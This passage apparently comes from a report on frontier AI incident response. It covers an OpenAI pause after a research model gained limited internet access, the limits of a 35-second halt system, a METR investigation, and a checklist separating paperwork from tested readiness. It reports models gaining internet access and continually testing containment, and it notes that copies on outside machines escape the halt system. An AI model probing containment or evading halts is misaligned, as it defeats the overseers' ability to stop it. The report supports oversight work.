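OpenAI paused for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause tested whether a company will interrupt its most valuable work, which is very hard to test in an exercise. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

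Thirty-five seconds is fast, but it covers only the last stage of a response. If the problem takes 85 days to notice, the full response still takes more than 85 days. The halt system also works only on jobs that OpenAI runs, so it wouldn't stop a copy on someone else's machines. And because OpenAI itself decided to pause, the pause doesn't show what would happen if a government wanted a company to stop and the company disagreed.

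Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, so outside investigation matters. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, eight weeks to investigate, with an option to extend. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. This should let METR check whether the published timeline is right and whether anyone inside the company saw warning signs earlier.

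### A checklist for telling evidence from paperwork

A reviewer can use the following list to question a government or company that claims to be ready. Every piece of evidence needs a date, because staff leave and models improve. A drill that went well in 2024 is weak evidence of readiness in 2027.

| Claim | Paperwork | Evidence of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will answer a warning | A phone number in the plan | Answer times from unannounced calls, including some at night |
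| We will notice an incident | A monitoring policy | The share of planted test incidents that staff caught, and how long each took |
| We can order a shutdown | A law that appears to give the power | A practice order that the right official signed and a cloud company carried out on a dummy account |
| We can stop our own models | A published halt procedure | An outsider's timing from the first unauthorised action to a confirmed stop |
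| Hospitals can recover | A backup policy | Timed restoration of records at hospitals that the reviewer chose |
| Other countries will help | A signed agreement | A joint drill, with each country's times and any refusals |
| We have learned from exercises | An announcement that the exercise was a success | A list of failures, a person responsible for fixing each one, and the result of a second test |
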